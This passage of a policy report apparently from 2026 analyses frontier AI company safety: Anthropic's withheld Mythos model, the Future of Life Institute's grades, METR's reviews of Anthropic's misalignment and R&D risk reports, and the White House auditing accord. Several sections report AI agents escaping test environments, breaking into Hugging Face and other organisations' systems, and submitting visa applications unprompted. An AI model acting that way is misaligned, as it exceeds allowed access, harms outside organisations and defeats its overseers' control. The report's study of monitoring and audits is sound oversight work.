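Six weeks later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, explains that Anthropic considered the model's cybersecurity abilities too advanced for a broad release. Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation.

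System cards normally tell customers what they are buying, but the Mythos card was mainly a warning, and most readers could not check it because they had no access to the model. Those who did have access acted as though the warning was justified. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April, weeks after the Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk. Chatham House adds that Anthropic's engineers reportedly helped the National Security Agency use it in cyber operations against adversaries. These agencies had no reason to flatter Anthropic, so their use of the model is fairly good evidence that it was as capable as Anthropic had claimed.

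The government then restricted two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June it barred all non-Americans, including foreign employees of American companies, from using them. Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By 1 July anyone could use Fable 5, which Anthropic says has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

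The Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of about three months if Fable 5 counts as comparable, or about five months if Astra was the first comparable model. That is enough time to fix many of the flaws a model finds, but probably not enough to get every hospital and small business to install the patches.

### Danger as advertising

Pouladian (2026), in *The Compute Confession*, argues that Anthropic withheld Mythos mainly because it lacked the hardware to serve it widely. If so, Anthropic gave up very little revenue, since it could not have sold the model to everyone anyway. Fable 5's later release doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic may have spent the intervening months improving its safeguards, obtaining more chips or both.

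Another criticism is that a warning of danger doubles as an advertisement. If a company announces that its model can break into well-defended systems, it also tells banks that the model could help defend theirs. The companies in Project Glasswing were the kind of customers Anthropic would want. Restricting the release could therefore have lowered or raised Anthropic's revenue. Suppose a general release would have earned $600 million over twelve weeks, while the partners paid $150 million. If the announcement brought in $300 million of new business for Anthropic's other models, the restriction cost the company $150 million. If it brought in $500 million, the company gained $50 million. Outsiders can't see the real figures, and even Anthropic may not know how much of its new business came from the announcement.

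If Anthropic's warnings were a sales strategy, it was a risky one. A company that exaggerates will disappoint its first partners, who can test the model themselves. Warnings can also alarm a government, as Anthropic found in June. In Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026), Jon Decker, a critic of the company, quotes a Trump administration official as saying that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay away. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported that customers now had another reason to use several AI suppliers, shortly before Anthropic and OpenAI were due to sell shares to the public.

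### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, and other critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses safety to obtain rules that favour it. Sacks has also said that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Decker makes a similar accusation, citing Anthropic's lobbying for limits on Nvidia chip exports and for restrictions on Chinese AI products, which compete with its own.

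The economic argument is sound but limited. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in sales, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million. The large company could support the rule sincerely and still benefit when the start-up gives up.

Anthropic gave part of its reply in comments on a draft report for California's governor. It called transparency "low-cost" and said that it already followed many of the report's recommendations. A rule that is cheap to follow does little to drive out small competitors. But a critic could cite the same comments as evidence of regulatory capture, because a rule requiring what Anthropic already does costs it almost nothing, while its rivals have to change. Since both a careful company and a self-interested one would support such a rule, it is more useful to ask whether the rule would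 reduce risk, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

If Anthropic intended its advocacy to win favours from the Trump administration, the advocacy worked badly. Within four months the administration had banned Anthropic from federal agencies and restricted its newest models. This does not prove that Anthropic was sincere, since a scheme can fail, but a company interested only in favourable treatment would have had good reason to change its message after February. Amodei was still defending that message in August, in what Kahn describes as a rare post on social media. In response to Sacks, Kahn also argues that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

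### Did restraint pay, and could Anthropic have known?

What a refusal shows about motive depends on what the company expected when it refused, not on what happened later. The Pentagon case is the strongest evidence of the three because Hegseth had stated the penalty two days before Amodei refused. Suppose Anthropic's managers saw a 30% chance that the government would impose the ban and the courts would uphold it, at a cost of $3 billion. The expected loss would be $900 million, plus up to $200 million from the agreement itself. A company guided by money alone would have refused only if it expected to gain more than $1.1 billion by doing so.

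Anthropic could foresee some benefit from refusing. It had recruited people who cared about safety, and some might have left if it had given in. Some customers would also admire the refusal. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for "public relations", and Hegseth called its stand "corporate virtue-signaling". Amodei did discuss the subject in an essay and a newspaper interview while the talks continued. But Anthropic had also spent weeks explaining its position in private emails and exchanging draft contract language, which a company interested only in publicity would have had less reason to do. Its managers were probably not confident that refusing would be profitable.

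The refusal may still reflect Anthropic's strength as much as its care. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* discusses gazelles that leap conspicuously when a predator approaches. The leap is a credible sign of fitness because a weak gazelle can't do it well. Anthropic could defy the Pentagon partly because its sales were growing fast and the government badly wanted its models. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he made the threat. A struggling company with the same principles might have had to accept the terms, and accepting them would not have proved that it cared less.

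The 2022 delay was also a sacrifice when Anthropic made it, because Amodei expected a release to bring money and attention. It is weaker evidence than the Pentagon refusal, mainly because most of what outsiders know about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. Withholding Mythos is weaker evidence still, because Anthropic could have foreseen the publicity and the interest from large customers, and a shortage of chips would have meant that it lost little revenue by waiting.

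A signal is weaker evidence of motive when the sender expects to profit from it, because careless companies will send it too. If 80% of careful companies and only 10% of careless ones would refuse a contract under a threat like Hegseth's, a refusal should raise an outsider's estimate that a company is careful from 50% to 89%. If withholding a model looks profitable, perhaps 60% of careless companies would do it along with 80% of careful ones, and the estimate should rise only to 57%.

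A signal can be profitable and still accurately describe what a company does. Holding back Mythos gave Anthropic's partners time to repair their software, and a bank that relies on that software benefits just as much if the motive was commercial. The motive matters when the bank wants to predict what Anthropic will do next. If Anthropic holds models back because customers reward the practice, the bank should expect it to stop when a rival's release starts drawing those customers away.

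## Outside grades and reviews of the companies

Few customers can tell whether a company held back a model for safety or for some other reason, but some outsiders study these companies professionally. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades them on public evidence. It doesn't need their permission, but it sees little that the public can't. METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed confidential Anthropic documents at the company's invitation, which gives it much more information than FLI has, but on terms that Anthropic sets.

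### How the AI Safety Index builds a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or pays outsiders who find flaws. They also sent each company 35 questions, and five answered. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, then gave letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

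Each letter grade stands for a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Suppose three reviewers give a company's safety framework a B, a C+ and a C, worth 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0. The average is 2.43, which counts as a C+ because it falls between 2.3 and the 2.7 needed for a B-. FLI averages the company's six domain scores to get its overall grade.

Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain, and not all of them grade every domain. FLI keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought a company mediocre or that the reviewers disagreed sharply.

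The table adds the July 2025 scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and the grades from the December 2025 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
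| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The leading companies' grades have improved since the first edition in 2024, when Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower. (A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes these grades from the magazine IEEE Spectrum.) Most of that improvement had happened by July 2025. Small changes since then mean little, because FLI has added indicators and changed the panel slightly. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but its score was only 0.02 short of a C+, and FLI still lists the grade as a C+ in one place.

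Existential safety has remained the weakest domain. In July, the best grade was a D+. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told the magazine that reviewers found this "kind of jarring" in companies that are openly pursuing superintelligence.

### Promises to pause

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. They criticised OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors and said Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change.

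The grades hardly reflect this criticism. Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade in that domain, because reviewers still found it the most detailed. Its overall score was 0.02 higher than a year earlier, when the promise to pause was still in force. Averaging explains part of this: even if dropping the promise had lowered Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter, its overall score would have fallen by only a sixth of a point. A customer who wants to know whether a company keeps its promises will learn much more from the reviewers' comments than from the grade.

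The comments also pointed to a weakness in how OpenAI handled models it had not yet released. OpenAI told FLI that outside testing of its model was complete only "after some period of broad internal use", and FLI advised it to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. FLI had not predicted that incident, and its reviewers had just given OpenAI the top score for risk assessment, but public evidence had been enough to show that the company was paying too little attention to unreleased models.

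### Objections to the grades

Many people doubt that FLI can be a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, started a well-known public statement on the danger of extinction from AI, and another, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

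FLI's choice of indicators is also open to criticism. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering FLI's own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A third indicator covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which is very easy for them to do.

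These complaints are reasonable, though they affect some uses of the index more than others. If worried reviewers mark everyone harshly, all the grades will be too low, but the ranking may still be right. A buyer comparing two suppliers can use the ranking, while a legislator who wants to know whether the whole industry is failing should be more careful with the grades. The panel's views could also distort the ranking by favouring companies that talk about the same dangers as the reviewers, as Anthropic does. But the reviewers also criticised Anthropic, calling its plan for existential safety "sensible but entirely inadequate" and objecting to its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

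Like the scores for the White House commitments, the index underrates companies that are careful but secretive. FLI acknowledges this and adds that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

Leaving out the information sharing domain, which rewards disclosure most directly, gives a rough test of how much this matters. Anthropic would average about 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8 and Meta 1.0, so the top four would keep their order. But most of the other domains also depend on published documents. The current harms domain depends on them less because it uses benchmark results and reported incidents, and there Meta falls behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Even that domain is an imperfect measure of care, because some safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general ability. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly advises readers to use the scores to compare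 how suppliers govern themselves, not how safely their products perform.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. It said that its business customers decide how to adapt its models and which safety controls to add, and that outsiders can examine the models independently. Part of this complaint is sound. One indicator asks whether a company stops users from training away a model's safeguards, but a company can't prevent this once anyone can download the weights. Researchers can also test a downloaded model as often as they like without asking its developer.

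But a company that publishes weights can still adopt a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral had neither, although it had promised a framework at Seoul. It also did not answer FLI's survey. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek publish weights too, and all three scored higher.

### Do the grades change anything?

Tegmark said of the first edition that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody". The Future of Life Institute (2026) later described the purpose as "creating reputational pressure" to counter competition that may reward profits over safety. This pressure can work only if a bad grade has consequences for the company.

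There is little evidence that the grades change what companies do. Tegmark told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and said that more than half of the companies now take part, after little interest at first. He has an obvious reason to think so, and answering a survey is a small step. xAI took part in every earlier edition but stopped answering in 2026. Meta has improved its framework and its grade, but it also faced legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. No company seems to have publicly attributed a change of policy to its grade.

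The leaders also have little reason to advertise a C+. But Anthropic has ranked first in every edition and could tell customers so, which means it may benefit from being graded better than its rivals even if the reviewers think all of them are doing badly.

### What METR saw in October

FLI's reviewers complained that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit", although METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments. Those reviews were more limited than an audit, but METR had read material that FLI never saw.

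Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026, covering February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The post also describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which the company had not noticed earlier.

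In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, so its tests should reveal most of what they can do. It has found some misalignment but expects little harm from it. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severely harmful aims in all situations without anyone having noticed. A model might still behave badly only in particular circumstances, but Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of the resulting harm.

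In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

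The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

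These conclusions are compatible. Suppose nobody can rule out a 20% chance that a model has harmful aims, but such a model would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe because it makes too many mistakes. The overall risk is then 1 in 5,000. If the next model is just as likely to have harmful aims but has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding, the risk rises to 1 in 50. A company that relies on its models' limitations to argue that the risk is low therefore has to make that argument again whenever the models improve, and they improved quickly in 2026.

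The review also showed why access matters. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. FLI's reviewers, however good, could not have discovered this without seeing those examples.

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered these criticisms. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was getting "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic may have seen a draft of the review by then, but it had promised embedded evaluators in September, so the announcement was probably not a response to METR's criticism.

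### More access, more redactions

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report about the automation of research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR found the sample too small and the questions badly framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

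That review probably had some effect. METR published an updated version of the review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But correcting a miscounted answer takes little effort, and neither version of the review delayed a model's release.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a more ambitious review that METR carried out from August to October. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3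 or 3 times.

With this deeper access, METR could share less of what it had learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from benefiting. METR did have the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to take METR's word.

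The assessment bore directly on Anthropic's policy, which at the time treated a plausible doubling of the pace of AI progress as a danger threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it made the threshold sound further away than the private estimate did.

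Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its assessment. Anthropic gave other reasons for the declaration and would have known METR's findings well before they were public, so the dates don't prove that METR caused it. They suggest, though, that an outside reviewer with good access makes it harder for a company to stay just below its own threshold.

### Who chose METR?

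METR took no payment for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. This is better than the usual arrangement for certificates, in which the company pays the auditor, but a reviewer can also become dependent on the company it reviews in ways that don't involve money.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff from assessing Anthropic. People also move between the two organisations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, as he explains in *Why I left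 Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

Social ties do not seem to have made METR lenient so far. Its reviewers used harsh language about Anthropic's evidence, and Benton warns in an essay that AI companies are imposing an "unprecedented level of risk" on society. Someone who has worked on Anthropic's safety team will also know where to look for problems. In a field this small, a rule against all such ties might leave nobody competent to do the work.

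Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes and METR has no power to delay a model. Anthropic deserves credit for expanding METR's access after a critical review in May. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would better test its willingness to do that, but METR has not yet made such a finding.

Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator in September, and wrote in October that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over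 five years, and concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, but the managers who run its evaluation business would still want to keep their main client. Accenture also earns money by helping other organisations adopt AI, so it has little reason to alarm those clients.

### Grades and reviews compared

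| | FLI's index | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it happens | FLI | Anthropic |
| Evidence | Public documents, news reports and a voluntary survey | Confidential reports and, since August, internal data and interviews |
| What the company can hide | Anything it has not published | Evidence behind the published conclusions |
| Companies covered | Nine, by the same method | One, with no comparable rating of its rivals |
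| Main danger | Rewarding good documents | Losing access after a harsh verdict |

Each method suits different questions. FLI can tell the public that four companies have weakened the same promise, because the promises were public and no company can stop FLI from comparing them. METR is better placed to judge whether a monitoring system works, but its reviews give little help to a customer comparing Anthropic with Google DeepMind, and can even mislead. Letting METR in has exposed faults in Anthropic's work, while a rival that gives no reviewer access may look better only because nobody has reported on it.

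### What stronger checking would need

The idea that companies should make promises outsiders can check goes back at least to 2020, when Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They asked developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough that evidence could count for or against them. They also proposed ways to produce that evidence, including outside audits and careful measurement of the computing power a project uses. Such measurement would have helped settle whether OpenAI gave its safety team the promised 20%.

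*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) develops the auditing proposal into four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much they can rely on an audit:

- **Level 1** is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. It resembles the better outside testing that companies already arrange, and relies heavily on what the company provides.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and extends the audit from individual systems to how the whole company manages risk.
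- **Level 3** depends much less on the company's word and makes it hard for the company to mislead its auditors.
- **Level 4** is continuous checking that should hold up even against a company determined to deceive, and could support an international treaty.

Suppose a company claims that its monitors catch 95% of its models' attempts to sabotage its work. At level 1, auditors might read the company's test results and question the engineers. At level 2, they might also choose their own test cases and check whether anyone acts on the alerts. At level 3, they might take records directly from the company's computers, in case staff had shared only the favorable ones. At level 4, they would also need assurance that the company was not running a model on computers it had not disclosed.

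By this scale, METR's October review probably falls short of level 1, since the reviewers read one report and tested nothing. The November assessment went further by using interviews and internal data, but METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline its requests. If certificates and reviews included their level, customers could see whether an auditor had tested a claim or only read it.

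More access alone will not be enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, who wants evaluators to have expertise and to use tests that others can repeat. Repeating the work is the best remedy for redactions. If the public can't see the evidence, a second team with the same access could analyse it independently and report whether it reached the same conclusion. If Anthropic chose both teams, they might still share its assumptions, so someone else should appoint at least one and pay it from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. Companies could arrange this voluntarily now, before Illinois begins to require annual audits in 2028.

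## The White House accord of September 2026

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that outsiders would check how they control their most advanced models. The text is a single page and, like the pledges of 2023 and 2024, has no legal force. Unlike those pledges, it deals mainly with who checks a company's safety work.

Reports disagree about the accord's name. The document Trump published is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" but lists the same six companies and four points, so both names refer to one agreement.

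The title can also mislead, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, while Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to use the term his way. The accord therefore applies to the models that companies are building and selling now.

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. (Some later reports name SpaceX, which now owns xAI.) Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier pledges but not this one. Anthropic, which got the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index, and xAI, which got an F, both signed, so a customer can't use the signature to tell them apart.

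### Why the companies signed then

Over the summer, several developers had lost control of models during tests. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mascellino adds that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls these incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

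Trump also had political reasons to act. Amodei and others were calling for slower development, and communities across the country were fighting data centre construction. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump still wanted data centres to expand quickly (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

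The administration had already chosen voluntary measures twice that summer. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials and the leading companies met at the White House in early August and settled on another voluntary framework, and that the government annoyed smaller developers by keeping its rules private. On the day of the accord, opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have made access before release compulsory.

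The companies and the president therefore had reasons to want a document that would calm the public without a new law or a slowdown. That is a reason to read the accord sceptically, though audits can reduce risk even if the people who agreed to them had mixed motives.

### The four layers

The accord sets out four layers of controls and auditing for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Suppose a company is testing a programming agent that should work offline, and the agent finds a way onto the internet. Each layer has a different job:

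1. The company's internal controls should detect the escape and stop it. These controls monitor what models can do and how well they behave, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that the monitoring was switched on for this test and that somebody closed the gap afterwards.
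3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, for instance by staging 100 fake escapes and counting how many set off an alarm.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone in the first three layers and make sure that the company fixes what they found.

This design fits the summer's failures fairly well. OpenAI had monitors that could probably have caught its agents before they got into Hugging Face, but nobody had applied them to the tests in question. An internal team assigned to find such gaps might have noticed. The fourth layer, a committee of independent directors, addresses a different problem. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee would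 let worried staff raise concerns without going through those executives, provided the internal team could report to it directly.

Publicly traded American companies already have much the same structure for their accounts. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, managers assess their own financial controls, an outside firm audits the larger companies' assessments, and a committee of independent directors hires and oversees that firm. Unlike the AI accord, the Act also created a board to inspect the auditors and set penalties, including prison, for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

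### What the accord leaves out

The accord's operative word is "should", which in ISO standards such as ISO 42001 marks a recommendation rather than a requirement ("shall"). The accord is a little firmer than a recommendation, because its signatories also commit to the four steps whether or not Congress makes them law. But it originally set no deadline, and it still has no penalty for ignoring the steps and no official with the power to enforce them. Companies also don't have to publish the auditors' findings.

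The accord also has no pass mark. If the auditor stages 100 escapes and the monitors catch 70, somebody has to decide whether the controls are working. With equally good monitors, a company that aimed for 60 would pass and one that aimed for 95 would fail. Each company also chooses its auditor and can decide how much to show them. A review of a few documents might satisfy the accord as well as months of testing would, although it falls short of the lowest of the four assurance levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

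The first layer covers "training and deployment", but the incidents that prompted the accord happened during tests of models, and testing is not clearly either one. The separate sentence about hacking probably fills this gap. A company that wanted to keep auditors away from its experiments could still dispute whether the accord covers them, much as OpenAI could argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment" under its own framework.

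The accord's most harmful omission may be that it does not address the publication of auditors' findings. Suppose an auditor tells a company that its monitoring is inadequate, and fixing it would delay a release by a month and cost $200 million. If the company releases the model anyway, only the auditor and people inside the company know. Customers will almost certainly not find out, so the risk of losing their trust is no deterrent. The accounting rules suggest an inexpensive remedy. A listed company must announce its auditor's resignation or dismissal within four business days. If AI companies promised the same, an auditor they ignored could at least alert the public by resigning, without revealing any secrets.

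### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase that CBS News used in the headline of *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. He also described it as "almost like a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg emphasised several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

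Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Rugaber and colleagues report that he said the technology has "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Zuckerberg's remark presents the accord mainly as a way of earning trust, while Amodei's implies that the companies have not yet earned it. Both men made the same promise, so only their remarks about the accord distinguish their positions, and such remarks are a weak signal because they are easy to make.

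A promise made in public to a president can bind a company even without a penalty clause, because the company fears what he might do. Trump's administration had banned Anthropic from federal agencies in February and restricted its newest models in June, so every chief executive at the table knew that he could hurt a company without waiting for Congress. A *Newsweek* commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected that morality is perhaps the last thing people associate with corporate boardrooms, but this objection overlooks the companies' fear of the president.

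But this fear has little to do with safety. The government's harshest measure against Anthropic was for refusing contract terms, not for carelessness. A company that wants to stay out of trouble with the White House may therefore learn to avoid public quarrels and embarrassing headlines, and an honest audit that finds serious faults could produce both.

### The task force and its deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The chairman's role matters because his agency can sue companies for deceiving their customers.

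The task force soon took its first action, following an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October it had adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No official body followed up on the 2023 commitments in this way, though it is unclear what the task force could do to a company that did not report an incident.

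On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the list that the White House published:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
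| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

The dates are an improvement because in January anyone will be able to ask six companies for the name of their auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the accord remains voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December and wait two years for the report. The last promise is weaker still because it only commits companies to aim to hold a meeting, so they can keep it even if no meeting takes place.

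The order of the dates is also odd, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. This could be useful if an auditor tells the company in January that its draft standards are too low. But the auditor could also end up assessing standards it helped to write, which would make it awkward to report later that they were inadequate.

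Much of this requires little new effort from Anthropic. METR had been studying the company from the inside since August, and Anthropic had announced its arrangement with Accenture in September. Anthropic can apparently decide whether either of them counts as its auditor under the accord. OpenAI already had an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that could review its decisions. The dates suggest that some of the six signatories had not taken even the first steps two months after signing, although companies also like to set deadlines for work they have nearly finished. The accord could change most at a company such as xAI, which had stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey and also has the most to gain from a lenient auditor.

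### Compared with the 2023 commitments

The accord is much shorter than the commitments the Biden White House negotiated in 2023, and the two documents are precise about different things.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Test models for misuse and dangerous abilities, using staff and outside experts | Monitor abilities and behaviour during training and deployment |
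| Models that act on their own | Pay attention in tests to models' use of tools and ability to copy themselves | Ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| Outside checks | Outside experts help look for flaws in models | An auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work |
| Internal oversight | No review team or board committee | Both |
| Theft of model weights | Protect unreleased weights, including from employees | No separate layer |
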